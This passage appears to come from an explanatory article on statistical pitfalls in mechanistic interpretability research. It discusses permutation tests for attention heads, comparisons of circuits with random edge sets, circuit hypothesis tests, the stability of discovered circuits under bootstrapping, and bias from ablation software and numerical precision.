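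Their search ranks heads by how much each head's direct contribution changes with the count, then tests the top 192 individually. It builds a set of up to 12 heads from the best 48, adding whichever head most improves the set's score at each step. In total, it tests about 700 heads and sets. Half of the score measures how much of the count effect disappears under zero ablation, and the other half measures how closely patching in average outputs from the other count reproduces the effect.

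The test starts with matched pairs of prompts, one with 50 Bs and one with 150, built from the same random ordering. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the search on the real data and score the selected heads on separate prompts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "low count" and "high count". If the count makes no difference to the model, the swapped data should look like the real data.
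3. Repeat the whole search on the swapped data, including the ranking, the shortlists and the patching averages.
4. Score the heads it selects on evaluation prompts whose labels have also been through random swaps.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 until there are 99 scores, and count how many are at least as high as the real one.

If that count is *c*, the *p*-value is (1 + *c*)/(99 + 1). The real heads scored 2.69, and none of the 99 trials matched them, so *p* = 0.01, the lowest value that 99 trials can give.

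For this test, Li and colleagues measure the score in logits:

score = ½ × (|Δ| − |Δ after ablation|) + ½ × (|Δ| − patching error)

where Δ is the count effect and the patching error is the average gap between Δ and the change that patching produces. Dividing by Δ would make the scores unstable, because random swaps bring Δ close to zero.

But the formula also makes the test easy to pass. Neither the remaining effect nor the patching error can be negative, so the score can't exceed |Δ|. The count effect in the main experiment was about 3.2. If all 96 evaluation pairs have effects of about that size, random swaps will typically leave an average effect of only 3.2/√96, or 0.33. No swapped trial could realistically score 2.69, however good its heads were. Heads that scored only 1 on the real data, less than a third of the full effect, would almost certainly have passed a test at the 5% level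 too. The result is good evidence that the search didn't create an effect from noise, but little evidence about whether these heads are the most important ones.

The researchers could run this test on only one of their four symbol orderings. The other three are fixed, so each count has only one possible prompt. Running that prompt 96 times produces the same result each time, so the sample size is still one. Random replacement values add a separate source of noise. Li and colleagues averaged 12 draws of these values, which reduces this noise but can't compensate for having too few prompts.

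They also compared the selected heads with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. In the most informative comparison, which used a different task, the model read 16 short reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed. It then answered a yes-or-no question about whether more reports supported one state than the other. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbolic prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, from 77.2% to 69.0%, while ablating matched random sets lowered it by 0.8 points.

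The search did not use these reports, so it couldn't have favoured heads that happened to matter for them. However, the paper gives no bootstrap interval for the 8.2 points. A separate experiment, also reported without intervals, found falls of 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

### Why beating random sets proves little

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges. The circuits come from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which a model receives a series of words, then the first five again, and must predict the word that came next in the series. The researchers used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture, and drew three datasets for each condition. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets.

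Outperforming random sets of edges is a weak test of a circuit, because the random sets have the right number of edges but those edges need not connect. In the largest model, the circuits keep about 2.8% of the edges. A random set of that size contains any particular chain of three edges only about once in 46,000 draws, so most random sets can't carry out a computation that needs several steps in sequence.

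Very different circuits can also beat random edges. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same frequency band. But across the five models, a circuit was 99–102% as accurate on test data from another draw as on test data from its own draw. Beating random edges therefore doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that works, or that each of its edges is necessary.

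The models evidently use much the same computation for words in different frequency bands. Circuits from the same band overlapped a little more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was larger than chance would explain in all five models. But edges found in only one band helped the others almost as much. In the largest model, adding them to the edges shared by all bands raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, while adding random edges raised it by 1 point.

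A positive control supports this. The researchers trained small models on a task with two rules and confirmed by direct ablation that six models used different components for each rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect real specialisation.

The paper is less convincing when it treats a non-significant difference as evidence of no specialisation. In Pythia-410M, the advantage on an edge's own condition was a statistically significant 1.6 points under resample ablation. Under mean ablation it was 6.8 points but not significant, because the noise was also greater.

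### Harder tests for a circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built better random controls from complete paths between input and output, and let these random circuits be larger than the circuit under test. The published IOI circuit still matched the full model significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

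This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random 90% of the edges usually omits something important. If 50 edges were all necessary, such a selection would include all of them only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). The comparison shows that the circuit contains important edges, but the circuit may also contain unnecessary ones.

Shi and colleagues therefore added three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit scores higher than the full model on about half of the prompts, within 10 percentage points.
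- Independence: after removing the circuit, the remaining model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge matters more than edges from random paths added to the circuit. The test uses a Bonferroni correction because it checks many edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
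| Copying a repeated pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a range of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and half of those in the years circuit, could be removed without making the circuit less faithful. A failure on the equivalence test is harder to interpret, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.001 lower on every prompt fails, while one with large errors passes if its scores are too high as often as they are too low.

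The null hypothesis in both the equivalence and independence tests is that the circuit is good, so a circuit may also pass because there are too few prompts to reveal its faults. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often bad circuits pass these two tests.

### How stable are discovered circuits?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, bootstrapped the data and repeated the search for a circuit 100 times. They used three tasks with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average exceeds 0.8, which for equal-sized circuits means sharing about 89%.

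The similarity was higher, at 0.790, when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. That seems doubtful, because a newly generated dataset has sampling noise too. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new samples of the same size, so some other difference between the experiments probably contributed.

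They also measured how much an edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with a common gradient-based estimate. Averaging over enough prompts still gives a precise estimate of the mean effect. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a search has to keep or discard each edge, and an error of 5% can easily reverse that decision for edges near the cut-off.

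Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On the years task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two choices of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, a similarity of 0.086. The difference in size accounts for part of this, since it capped the similarity at 10/28, or 0.36. On IOI, the lowest similarity was 0.071, between circuits of six and nine edges that shared one edge. But both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable a good IOI circuit would be.

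Some instability would remain even with unlimited data. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, more prompts won't show which one belongs in the circuit. Méloux and colleagues note that their measurements can't separate this ambiguity from ordinary noise.

### Noise and bias

More data reduces noise but not bias. Suppose that 3 of the 5 points lost in the 200-question example come from an unsuitable replacement value rather than from losing the layer's information. Using 20,000 questions would cut the standard error from 2.3 points to 0.23 and make the drop look conclusive, but the replacement value would still account for 3 of the 5 points.

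The software that runs the model can also introduce bias. Ablation requires access to the model's activations, so researchers often use different software for it than for their ordinary tests. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops on 13% of episodes with their ablation software, compared with under 1% in their usual software. They used the ablation software for both the intact and the ablated model, and the loops were equally common in each. If they had run the intact model in their usual software, the ablation would have appeared to cause the loops.

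Numerical precision can also change a model's answers. In one experiment, more than one label in ten changed when the same model ran with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. At that rate, over 20 labels would change in a test of 200 questions, about as many as the 22 answers that changed when we removed the layer. If such changes are equally likely to raise or lower the score, they add noise that averages out over more questions. If they mostly go one way and affect only one of the two runs, they bias the result, and adding questions won't remove that bias.
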